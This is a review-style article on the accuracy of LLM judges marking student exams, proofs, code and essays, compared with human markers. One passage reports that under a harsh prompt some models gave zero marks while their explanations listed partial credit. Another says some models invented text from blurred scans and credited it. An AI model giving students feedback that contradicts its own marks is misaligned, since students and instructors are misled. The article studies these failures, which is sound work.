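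One student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave the answer 2 marks out of 14. Gemini called the mistake a major error but awarded 11, because it gave credit for later work on the wrong function. Another student named the law of cosines and wrote down three equal side lengths without showing the algebra. The expert gave 9 marks out of 14, while Gemini gave all 14 on the assumption that the student must have done the algebra.

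Gemini found the error in the first case and noticed the missing algebra in the second, but it deducted too few marks for them.

### Are students' mistakes too surprising for a model?

The researchers argue instead that models make a limited range of predictable mistakes, while students' mistakes are more varied and harder for a judge to predict. To test this, they collected the passages that had lost marks, 278 by students and 328 by models, and examined them in two ways.

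The first comparison used an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The average distance to the nearest neighbours was 0.176 for student errors and 0.114 for model errors. The model errors also formed tighter clusters.

How the researchers collected the answers could explain some of this difference. For each problem, the real answers came from 16 students, but the model answers came from only seven models, which wrote two or three each. A model will often repeat its mistake when it answers the same question again. The researchers also chose the student answers to preserve a broad range of error types. When they removed the three Qwen models, the distance between model errors rose from 65% to 85% of the distance between student errors, though removing points from any set also tends to increase the distances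 between those that remain.

In the second probe, which measured predictability, the researchers gave a small model the beginning of a flawed passage and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any token in the step that came next in the passage. This averaged 0.11 for students' steps and 0.33 for model-written ones. Longer steps tend to score higher on this measure because they contain more tokens that might match. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, doesn't have that flaw. It was 1.6 to 5.4 times higher for the students' steps, depending on which model did the predicting.

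However, perplexity also depends strongly on wording. When the researchers rewrote the students' steps in textbook style and kept the mathematics the same, perplexity rose more than sevenfold with two of the three models, so it is hard to tell how much of the original gap came from unusual reasoning. They also compared the two sets only as wholes. A stronger test would check whether the judges made their largest errors on the students whose steps were hardest to predict.

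The 64 disagreements suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the judges are too forgiving about missing steps. Students in an exam often leave steps out, but the model-written answers came from a prompt that required clear step-by-step reasoning and all necessary calculations. A forgiving judge will lose little accuracy on answers that contain every step. The marking prompt also encouraged leniency by instructing judges to credit correct reasoning even if the presentation was poor. Two of the revised prompts the researchers tried kept that instruction, and neither helped.

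The test of writing style also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, that the judges didn't know the expected standard. When 72 badly marked student answers were rewritten in a standard format, the marks for 64 were still at least two out, but the rewriting deliberately preserved every omission. The best evidence against this explanation is that examples barely helped. Two marked answers to the same problem should have given the judges some idea of the standard, but Gemini still gave exactly the right mark to only 38.3% of student answers.

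### How fair was the comparison?

The student and model-written answers had similar scores. About 26% of student answers and 30% of model-written ones earned no more than a fifth of the marks, while 30% of student answers and 25% of model-written ones earned more than four-fifths. These bands are wide, so one set may still have contained more completely wrong or completely correct answers, which are the easiest to mark exactly.

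Handwriting is a more serious difference, because only the student answers had to be transcribed. Software read the scanned scripts, a language model cleaned up the text, and the judges worked from an English version. The researchers compared the text with the scans and removed answers that transcription errors might have affected. Any errors they missed would have made the judges look worse only on the student answers. Researchers could measure this effect by copying the model-written answers out by hand and putting them through the same process.

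The experts' marks are unlikely to explain the judges' errors. The 50 answers showed no large disagreements, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%, which is still far below Gemini's 28.7%. The researchers also corrected teachers' marks they found to be wrong, which probably helped the judges.

But two people who apply the same mark scheme can agree closely and still be stricter than examiners elsewhere. The student who got 2 out of 14 would have done better in an exam that gave marks for correct working after an earlier mistake. Nobody double-marked the model-written answers, so it's possible that people find those easier to mark too.

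### An entrance exam marked by yes-or-no criteria

Schaus and Ronval report much closer agreement on real handwritten work. They used 1,752 scripts from the June 2026 entrance exam for civil engineering at UCLouvain in Belgium, which has separate papers in geometry, trigonometry, algebra and analysis. Schaus had developed the grading software. For each question, Gemini 3.8 Flash received an image of the answer and a list of criteria like those in the trigonometry example. It decided only whether the answer met each criterion, and an ordinary program added up the marks. Its instructions were to accept equivalent methods and forgive minor copying slips.

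Before the full run, the researchers adjusted the wording of the criteria using at most five scripts per question. The correlation between Gemini's totals and the human markers' totals ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, and the mean absolute error (MAE) ranged from 4.7% to 7.1% of the available marks. Gemini's marks showed almost no compression. The slope of the line relating them to the human marks was between 0.92 and 1.00, compared with 0.25 to 0.30 for the psychology assignments.

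Gemini reached the same pass-or-fail decision as the human markers on 92% of geometry scripts and 85% of trigonometry scripts. The trigonometry disagreements involved about 65 candidates, nearly all close to the pass mark. Some large disagreements were due to human mistakes, such as a marker clicking "100% correct answer" for a blank response.

The Belgian results look far better than those in *RealMath-Eval*, but the two studies report different statistics. Gemini 3 Pro's typical error of 1.7 marks is about 12% of a 14-mark problem. In the Belgian papers, the typical error was 6% to 10% of the total, but each total combines three or four questions, whose errors partly cancel. If the questions carry equal marks and their errors are independent, the typical percentage error on a single question is √3 times as large for three questions and twice as large for four, or about 12% to 18%. It is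 smaller than that if the errors tend to go in the same direction. Gemini 3.8 Flash may therefore have marked individual questions no more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro did.

Researchers also interpret the same level of agreement differently. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, had GPT-5 mark handwritten work from a large first-year exam. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, report that its squared correlation with the teaching assistants' marks was 0.85. This is a correlation of 0.92, the same as Schaus and Ronval found on the Belgian trigonometry paper. Schaus and Ronval call their agreement remarkably tight, while Kortemeyer and colleagues call theirs moderate and consider it inadequate for high-stakes use.

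The Belgian study compares Gemini with only one human mark per script, and a second would help to settle which description is fairer.

### Reading the page

Levine and colleagues separated mistakes in reading from mistakes in marking. They used 600 photographed answers to five questions from two University of Illinois courses. Their mark schemes also consisted of separate items that an answer either met or didn't. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of three models, agreeing with the instructors on 89% to 99% of items, depending on the question. Misreading the student's work accounted for 87% of its disagreements.

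Blurred and rotated photographs caused many of these errors. People could often work out what a student had meant from a partly legible page, whereas the models sometimes invented text. When the invented text resembled the reference solution in the prompt, the student got credit for an answer they hadn't written. Gemini made about 2.5 times as many errors in students' favour as against them.

The exception to this pattern was GPT-5.1's marking of a question about error vectors. The rubric accepted either a vector or its negative, since the problem didn't specify which to use, but GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected the negative. On that question, 76% of its disagreements came from applying the rubric wrongly.

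### From final answers to proofs

The simplest marking task is checking a final answer. Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, asked three OpenAI models whether 18,000 worked solutions to 20 college algebra questions matched the answer key. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with human markers 94.47% of the time. But older language models had written all the solutions, and the judge gave no partial credit.

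Even on this task, the models did badly on some questions. Human markers judged only 17% of the solutions to the sixth question correct, so marking every solution incorrect would have agreed with them 83% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them 79% of the time, and GPT-4o 67%.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) found much weaker agreement when it tested six models as graders of an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. The exam had seven open-ended questions, and 28 students took it. A strict prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, while a lenient one allowed credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or presentation. The lenient prompt reduced every model's average error per question, and the lowest was 1.87 marks. Even with this prompt, no model matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of answers,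 averaged over the questions.

For the whole exam, the lowest MAE was 8.00 marks, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the lenient prompt. The human totals spanned about 30 marks. If they were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 7.4, and giving every student the class average would have produced an MAE of only about 6.

The lenient prompt also reduced Gemini's correlation with the human totals from 0.58 to 0.34, though neither figure is precise with 28 students. There was only one set of human marks, so careless marking may be part of the problem. The test setup may be too, because the researchers used commercial chat interfaces, and one model failed on the full set of answers until they split the set into three.

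The judges in *RealMath-Eval* were often too generous, but the stricter prompt here made the judges too harsh, so models evidently don't have a fixed standard for partial credit.

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants on a harder kind of work, a proof question from a Princeton computer science course. The question had five parts, each building on the ones before. For each part of 30 students' answers, a graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and the system each chose one of several levels of solution quality.

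The two assistants chose the same level 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. The model agreed with nearly everyone on the first part, but it agreed with each group only 33% of the time on the last part, while the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time.

o3-mini usually spotted real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's, even though the prompt said solutions didn't have to match. It was already an old model when the study appeared, so newer ones may do better.

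### An exam marked by Claude Code

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models work with files and carry out long tasks. After a single instruction, Claude Code organised the marking itself, dividing most of 60 handwritten computer graphics exams among ten copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The answers were in a mixture of Arabic and English.

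On 20 of the exams, Claude's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with AlGhamdi's own marks and a mean absolute error of 0.85 out of 20. But AlGhamdi calculated these figures after comparing the two sets of marks, raising eight of the human marks to match Claude's, and overriding seven of Claude's.

A separate group of 15 exams gives a cleaner result because AlGhamdi didn't adjust any of those marks. The correlation was still 0.95, but the mean absolute error was 1.45 marks, and Claude's totals were 1.18 marks too high on average. Besides awarding marks for keywords in answers that showed no understanding, Claude sometimes misread crossed-out choices and hand-drawn diagrams.

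### Where agreement is closest

These studies used different models, students and mark schemes, so we can learn little about what makes work easy to mark by comparing their headline figures. Comparisons within a study are more useful. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) provides another such comparison, using six open-weight models to mark 92 software design diagrams from a first-year exam.

| Study | Judge | Closer agreement | Weaker agreement |
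|---|---|---|---|
| *RealMath-Eval* | Gemini 3 Pro | Model-written answers: 68% | Student answers: 38% |
| Mahinpei and colleagues, main study | o3-mini | First part of a proof: 97–100% | Last part: 33% |
| Mahinpei and colleagues, pilot on short problems | o3-mini | Answers without mistakes: 85% | Answers with mistakes: 25% |
| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6 | Multiple choice: 99% | Drawing: 55% |
| *Beyond Grading Accuracy* | Six open-weight models | Identifying a class in the diagram: 97.5% | Items about a class introduced late in the problem: 55–60% |

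LLM judges and human markers agreed most when the work was correct, or when the marker only had to check for one specific thing. They agreed less when a mark depended on earlier steps or on how serious a mistake was. Testing a judge on a strong class can therefore make it look better than it is, because the work contains fewer mistakes to weigh.

The format of the mark scheme probably matters too. The Belgian and Illinois studies, which broke each question into separate criteria, reported close agreement. Under the Princeton rubric, the marker had to distinguish "significant and concrete partial progress" from "some concrete partial progress", a difference of 2 marks out of 8 in the sample rubric. None of these studies marked the same scripts under both kinds of scheme, so we can only infer that separate criteria help. Separate criteria also require the examiner to decide in advance what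 each step is worth, which is much harder for an open-ended proof than for a trigonometric equation.

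## What happens when the prompt, the model or the course changes

On AlGhamdi's computer graphics exam, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lecturer's marks, after some adjustments on both sides. On the psychology assignments from three English universities, the same model reached a rank correlation of only 0.485. Each figure applies only to this version of Claude, working from one prompt on one group of students' answers to one assessment. All of these change routinely, because staff reword instructions, providers replace models, and each year's exam has new questions.

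### A computer vision exam marked 171 ways

Habibullah and colleagues tested how such changes affect marks on two real exams. The main one was a practical in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Each of 570 students wrote code for questions worth 35 marks, and two people marked every script independently. The researchers then marked the exam with 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings. The standard prompt contained the question, the rubric, a reference solution, marking guidelines and a list of every item that could earn marks. It also included the line "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant."

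With this prompt, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.64 marks against the average of the two human marks. The two humans differed from each other by 2.61 marks on average. Averaging the human marks lowers the machine's MAE, so it is fairer to compare 1.64 with about 2.26, the MAE of a machine whose errors are as large as a human marker's.

The paired test, which treats the model as a third marker, gave the same result. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash's marks and each human's was 0.54 marks smaller than the gap between the humans' own marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.37 marks smaller, with both the standard prompt and a more lenient one. Three other configurations were level with a human marker: GPT-5.5 with either prompt, and the cheaper Gemini Flash-Lite when it reasoned before answering. Claude Opus 5 did worse than a human marker, with a gap 1.13 marks larger than the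 one between the humans.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a general model can mark real student work as consistently as people do. None of these models had trained on marks from the exam, every student had two independent human marks, and the paired test removes the advantage that averaging gives a machine. Choosing the best of many configurations on the same students makes the winner look slightly better than it is, but the result held on a second exam, worth about 65 marks, from a machine learning course with 1,038 students. On that exam, the human markers differed by 5.13 marks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an MAE of 3.40.

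Both exams were fairly well suited to machine grading because the prompt supplied a reference solution and an itemised rubric. Good agreement on these exams is therefore weak evidence that a model would agree with human markers on history essays.

### Two sentences that stopped the marking

The researchers next replaced the "strict but fair" sentence with three harsher ones. They told the model that it was a harsh teaching assistant and should award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or out of line with the rubric. The last sentence was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." A lecturer worried about grade inflation could easily write similar instructions.

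With the standard prompt, the 17 open-weight models in the study had mean absolute errors (MAEs) between 2.85 and 7.49. With the harsh prompt, 14 of them had an MAE of at least 8, the researchers' threshold for a collapse, and larger models did not reliably avoid this. Three models awarded almost no marks. On an exam where the human average was about 26 out of 35, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave an average of 0.00, and GLM-4-9B gave 0.56.

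The word "harsh" accounted for little of the error. When the researchers changed it to "fair" and kept the other two sentences, Mistral's MAE was still 25.05. They then tested each sentence separately on three models. The opening sentence changed each model's error by less than two marks. The ban on partial credit made Llama and Mistral stop marking. For the third model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the instruction to award the minimum produced a larger error than the ban, with an MAE of 15.55 compared with 12.92.

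The models were told not to give partial credit, and a human assistant under the same rule would also give lower marks. But the human markers thought the typical student had earned about three quarters of the marks, so a zero for everyone is hard to explain as strictness. The models also couldn't run the code, so they had to guess whether it worked. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a zero came with an explanation that listed partial credit, so a student would see feedback that contradicted the mark.

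The researchers do not settle on a cause for the collapse. The ban may contradict the rubric, which requires credit to be given item by item, but removing the itemised list made the collapse worse in all five model families where they tried it.

Closed models, which run only on their providers' systems, did better. The table lists their MAEs. The last row gives an estimate of the MAE for a machine as erratic as a human marker, based on the same assumptions as the 2.26 above.

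| Model | Computer vision, standard prompt | Computer vision, harsh prompt | Machine learning, standard prompt | Machine learning, harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |
| As erratic as a human marker | 2.26 | 2.26 | 4.44 | 4.44 |

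No model's accuracy collapsed with the harsh prompt, but none met the accuracy requirement in the table's last row on the computer vision exam. GPT-5.5 had been as accurate as a human marker on that exam before the prompt's three sentences nearly doubled its error.

### The same instruction on a different exam

On the machine learning exam, the harsh prompt made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and the other seven better. Three of the ten collapsed, and Llama-3.1-8B again stopped awarding marks.

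The harsh prompt made some models more accurate because they had been marking too generously. If a model gives every student 6 marks too many and the harsh prompt lowers all its marks by 8, its error falls from 6 marks to 2. The same prompt would make an accurate model's marks 8 too low. With the standard prompt, 15 of the 17 models over-marked the machine learning exam, and the more a model over-marked, the more the harsh prompt tended to help (the correlation was −0.73). On the computer vision exam, no model over-marked by more than 1.68 marks on average, and the harsh prompt helped none of them.

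A lenient prompt had effects that were just as unpredictable. It cut GPT-5.4's error on the computer vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69 by offsetting the model's harsh marking, but raised its error on the machine learning exam from 4.30 to 8.30. A lecturer who tested the prompt only on the computer vision exam would have had good reason to keep it.

Results on the first exam were also no help in choosing a model for the second. Across the 17 open-weight models, errors on the two exams had a correlation of −0.07. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the least accurate on computer vision but statistically indistinguishable from the best on machine learning. Both exams came from the same university and covered related subjects, so an error rate from a history course at another institution is unlikely to be a better guide.

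The effect of adding a detailed rubric to the prompt also varies between courses. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 1,200 answers in which second-year students wrote Linux commands, and compared the marks with those of three instructors. A detailed rubric improved agreement for every model, and it mattered more than which company's model was used. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best, with an intraclass correlation of 0.888. On the psychology assignments, by contrast, the full rubric made no difference to two models and increased the third one's error. A rubric probably helps a model more when it lists exactly what a short command must contain than when it separates "excellent" from "outstanding" argument.

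### Repair by training on marked answers

Habibullah and colleagues found that a modest amount of fine-tuning largely removed the weakness. They trained each of five small open-weight models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams, using the average of the two human marks as the target, and held back a fifth of the students for testing. They also trained versions on one exam only. The table shows the five models' average MAE on the held-back students.

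| Marked answers used in training | Computer vision exam | Machine learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| From the other exam only | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| From the same exam only | 1.90 | 3.54 |
| From both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| Difference between the two human markers | 2.83 | 5.19 |

After training on both exams, the models disagreed with the humans less than the humans disagreed with each other in nine of ten comparisons (five models on two exams), though two of the nine differences were small. The tenth comparison was a tie. Harsh prompts changed the trained models' error by at most 0.32 marks. Before training, a harsh prompt had raised the mean absolute error of one of the same models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from 4.06 to 23.81.

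The test set and the training set contained answers to the same questions, so the bottom rows of the table apply to a course where people mark several hundred scripts and the machine marks the rest. The second row, where the models were trained only on marks from the other exam, is more relevant to a university with a new exam paper. Training still helped there, but both MAEs were higher than the gap between the human markers.

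Human marks from a particular exam can therefore make even a small, free model reliable on that exam, but this doesn't show that the model can grade a new exam without marked examples.

### How widely published results vary

Reviews of earlier research cover far more courses than this one university's, although mostly with older models. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, in which quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Some of that range comes from differences in the essays, the human markers and the reporting, since some researchers published only their best figure. Ranges within a single study are more informative. In Lee and others (2024), QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompting method and the set of essays.

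Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues reviewed 46 studies in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*. Of the 24 that reported a QWK, ten had values of 0.60 or below, nine were between 0.61 and 0.80, and five were higher. Twelve studies found that models marked too generously and thirteen that they marked too harshly, with one study in both groups, so no standard correction could suit all of them.

*Large Language Model-Powered Automated Assessment* (Emirtekin, 2025) reviews 49 studies published between 2018 and October 2024. AlGhamdi gives the review's range of QWKs as 0.45 to 0.99, but only the 0.99, for short answers in medical education, is a QWK. The 0.45 is an intraclass correlation from a comparison of GPT-4 with one experienced marker. The review also mixes prompted chatbots with fine-tuned versions of BERT, an earlier kind of language model, so a university can't tell from this range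 what to expect from a chatbot. *Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* (2025), a review of 42 studies, also found mixed results, with good performance on closed-ended and short-answer questions.

Researchers often test models on public collections of essays, which are easy to obtain and already have human marks. The 65-study review reported that agreement tended to be higher on these collections than on smaller sets of classroom work, but it did not test this statistically. One possible reason is that public collections often have trained markers, who agree with each other more closely. Another is that the students in them often vary widely in ability, which raises QWK.

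Models may also have been trained on the public essays. ASAP, the essay collection that Favero and colleagues found in 14 of their 46 studies, has been public since 2012. Sunkavalli tested for this by giving 11 models the opening of an essay and checking whether they continued it word for word. None showed signs of having memorised the essays, though the test would not detect familiarity short of word-for-word recall.

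New collections of essays are closer to ordinary teaching but usually small. Of the 20 that Favero and colleagues counted, 14 had 120 essays or fewer, and no other study in their review had used any of them. Essays that test subject knowledge are even scarcer. Only seven of the 65 studies in the other review concerned essays for a subject such as physics, while 55 concerned language learning.

### A pilot with no agreement

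Even a carefully divided rubric can fail on an ordinary course. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) describes a system that combined software tests with an LLM and split one assignment's rubric into 24 items. In a 2025 pilot on a first-year engineering course with 191 students at UNSW Canberra, the system processed 120 submissions and set 41 aside for manual review.

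On the other 79 submissions, the correlation between the system's and the tutors' marks was −0.177, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to +0.05, so the sample was large enough to rule out a useful positive correlation. The system's average mark was also lower, at about 60 compared with the tutors' 81.

Qiu and colleagues point out that both sets of marks were concentrated towards the top of their range, and suggest that the system and the tutors recognised similar differences in quality. This doesn't follow, because shuffling the tutors' marks at random among the students would leave their distribution unchanged.

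The sample feedback suggests a more mundane cause, which is that the software may have failed to pass some students' work to the model. Where a tutor praised a student's "Excellent re-use of code and documentation", the system's feedback was that the code and text were missing. If this happened often, the correlation is weak evidence about the judgment of the model, which the paper doesn't name. But students receive their marks from the whole system, so a high agreement figure for the model alone would not have protected them.

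### When the provider changes the model

A department's marks can change even when its prompt stays the same, because the provider has replaced the model. Sunkavalli measured this effect by having older and newer versions give each of the same 977 Brazilian practice essays a mark out of 1,000.

| Change of version | Average machine mark minus human mark | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
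| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

In all five cases the average mark changed by more than chance could explain, rising in two and falling in three, while the correlation stayed level or rose slightly. A department that monitored only the correlation would have judged Sonnet 4.6 a small improvement on Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays 133 points less on average. QWK, which is sensitive to differences in average marks, fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

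A drop of 133 points is 0.74 of the standard deviation of the human marks. On the Nottingham psychology assignments, where the standard deviation was 6.8 marks, an equivalent drop would be about 5 marks, or half a degree class. If the department had been adding 56 points to each of Sonnet 4.5's marks to match its human markers, and kept doing so after the switch, the average would still be 133 points too low. Students who submitted before the switch would have an advantage over those who submitted after.

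These were all openly named versions, so an attentive user could have seen the change coming. A silent update has the same effect without the warning. Sunkavalli notes that some model names on commercial services are only labels, which a provider can switch to a different version. To watch for this, Sunkavalli had every model re-mark the same 12 essays at intervals. The check found no silent change, but it caught the provider's withdrawal of Sonnet 4 partway through the study. Users can therefore keep to a particular version only as long as the provider offers it.

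Newer versions of a model aren't always better judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax on sets of AI outputs that people had already judged. No release was reliably more accurate than the one before it, and no model tested was best on every set. The outputs were not student work, but the results give a department no reason to assume that an upgrade will improve its marking.

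Open-weight models avoid the problem because a university can download one and keep using the same file for years. But they were also the models that performed much worse when Habibullah and colleagues changed the prompt, at least until they were trained locally.

### Testing on local work

Local validation means testing a marking system on the institution's own assignments and marks before using it. The test should use the same model version, full prompt and file-handling software as the real marking, on the kind of work the course sets. Two people need to mark the sample independently, because otherwise there is no human benchmark. The department should choose its prompt using a different sample, as the psychology researchers did. Habibullah and colleagues also recommend trying several prompts, including ones written by instructors, and reporting bias alongside MAE to show whether the system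 tends to mark too high or too low.

Once the system is in use, the department can check for changes in marking with a small, fixed set of essays. Whenever the model might have changed, the department has it re-mark the essays and compares the new marks with the old ones. In Sunkavalli's data, re-marking 20 essays would have been enough to detect each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

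The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of essays. Suppose the difference between two model versions' marks varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 5 marks. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average change is 5 / √20 = 1.1 marks, so a shift of 4 marks will stand out but a shift of 1 will not. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 0.5 marks. Comparing averages can still miss an update that raises the marks of weak essays and lowers those of strong ones by the same amount.

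Correcting a model's average mark takes few human-marked essays. Sunkavalli's models had a typical error of 191 points out of 1,000 before correction. Adjusting each model's average with ten human-marked essays reduced this to 167. Using 100 essays reduced it only to 160, and the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays.

Double marking takes the most staff time, and it uses up part of what zero-shot marking saves. A course with 1,000 students can have two people mark 100 scripts and leave the other 900 to the model. A course with 50 students would have to use work from earlier years, when the questions and perhaps the students were different. An exam board that writes a new paper for every session would have to repeat the double marking between the exam and results day, because a model that matched human markers on the last paper may not match them on the next.

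## Whether agreement shows that the right qualities are being marked

A department can double-mark a sample of essays, find that a model agrees closely with its staff, and still not know what the model is responding to in the essays. Agreement shows how similar the two sets of marks are, but not whether either set measures historical argument.

### The marker who counts words

Suppose an examiner marks history essays by counting the words and awarding one mark for every 40. In the first year, nobody knows this. The stronger students happen to write more, so the examiner's marks nearly match those of a panel of historians who read every essay. The next year, the students are just as able, but they have learned the rule and all pad their essays to 3,000 words.

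| Student | Historians' mark, both years | Words, first year | Word counter's mark, first year | Words, second year | Word counter's mark, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1,800 | 45 | 3,000 | 75 |
| 2 | 52 | 2,120 | 53 | 3,000 | 75 |
| 3 | 58 | 2,280 | 57 | 3,000 | 75 |
| 4 | 65 | 2,600 | 65 | 3,000 | 75 |
| 5 | 72 | 2,880 | 72 | 3,000 | 75 |

In the second year, everyone gets a First, and the word counter's mean absolute error rises from 0.4 marks to 16.6. The word counter is perfectly reliable in both years, but its agreement with the historians falls from almost perfect to useless. A mark is valid if the evidence supports the meaning and use given to it, and the word counter's marks were never valid. Even in the first year, a brilliant essay of 1,800 words would have got 45.

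On the American school essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, word counts matched the human scores better than any single model did.

Teachers, like students, adapt to how work is marked. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, warn that if a machine rewards only long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. A machine that agreed with examiners when it was introduced could then make pupils' writing worse.

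### Two ways to miss the target

Testing specialists use the term "construct" for the quality a mark is meant to measure. A mark can fail to measure the construct accurately by leaving out part of it or by rewarding something that doesn't belong to it. For example, a judge leaves out part of the construct if it checks whether a history essay names the causes of a war but not whether the essay weighs them. A judge that gives extra credit for long sentences rewards something irrelevant, and the models that marked the psychology assignments from three English universities may have done this.

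Which qualities are irrelevant depends on the test. Spelling is relevant in an English language exam but not in a test of how students would resolve a quarrel in a team. The same judge could therefore be valid for one course but not another.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge's verdict to stay the same when an edit leaves quality unchanged and to change when quality does. Judge B, which gives every essay a 3, always meets the first condition but never the second.

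### Short essays and small mistakes

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which qualities lay behind disagreements between models and human markers in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. Six models used a rubric to mark 5,269 essays, some by American school pupils and some by undergraduates learning English. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, and three generations of Meta's Llama. On the school essays, the human markers' QWK with each other was 0.72, while every model's QWK with them was below 0.30. On the undergraduate essays, the highest QWK for any model was 0.34.

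The researchers then read the essays on which the models and humans disagreed most. The models had given higher marks than humans did to essays that were readable and on topic but short, with little support for their claims. They had given lower marks than humans did to longer, well-developed essays with minor spelling or grammar slips, and their comments pointed out the slips.

This is a plausible account of what the models reward, but compression could produce much of the same pattern. Essays with low human marks tended to be short and essays with high ones long, so a model that avoided both ends of the scale would over-mark short essays and under-mark long ones even if it ignored length. The evidence about slips is also inconclusive. Error-checking software found at least one mistake in every essay with the top human mark, so there were no flawless top essays for comparison. A comment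 about a missing comma doesn't prove that the comma lowered the mark. Correcting the slips and marking the same essays again would be a better test.

The models also differed from one another. Mathew and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 the same rubric for one set of school essays and estimated which kinds of comment best predicted each model's marks. For GPT-4.1 it was praise for ideas, while for GPT-3.5 it was criticism of style, organisation and conventions such as punctuation.

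### Ten criteria for a story

A single overall mark makes it hard to tell which qualities a judge has noticed, so *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared marks on separate criteria. In the study, 37 German teachers rated 20 stories by pupils in years 7 and 8, using a scale of 1 to 6 for nine specific criteria and an overall judgment. Three to seven teachers rated each story. Each of five models marked every story ten times, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives some of the figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, the two models that agreed best with the teachers.

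| Criterion | Correlation with teachers: GPT-4o | Correlation with teachers: o1 | Teachers' average | o1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 0.85 | 0.81 | 3.43 | 2.91 |
| Expression and sentence structure | 0.63 | 0.68 | 3.74 | 4.11 |
| Plot logic | 0.59 | 0.61 | 3.93 | 5.19 |
| Main part | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.77 | 4.78 |
| Introduction | 0.33 | 0.13 | 3.85 | 4.87 |
| Overall judgment | 0.58 | 0.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

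o1's overall correlation of 0.74 would pass the testing industry's minimum of 0.70, yet its marks for introductions had almost no relationship with the teachers'. It was more than a mark too generous on plot logic. It was also about half a mark harsher on spelling, although that difference could be due to chance.

The teachers' overall judgments followed the main part and the plot most closely, while GPT-4o gave more weight to spelling and vivid language. TUM's *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), a summary by the Munich university that led the study, advises using models for feedback on language but not letting them replace teachers' judgment of ideas and storytelling.

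With only 20 stories, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for o1's correlation of 0.47 on the main part runs from about 0 to 0.75 and overlaps with the interval for spelling. Teachers probably also agree more about spelling than about whether an introduction is exciting, which alone would lower the correlation for introductions.

A model that gives a mark for each criterion may not be judging each one separately. GPT-3.5's marks for nearly every pair of criteria correlated at 0.8 or higher, so they may all reflect one overall judgment of the work. o1's marks varied more from one criterion to another, as the teachers' did.

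Models can also share a standard that differs from that of human markers. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of academic English by graduate students writing in a second language, found that the models agreed with one another more than with human assessors in virtually all cases. The models' scores for the use of connecting words, such as "however", consistently differed from the human scores by more than one point.

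### Keywords in science answers

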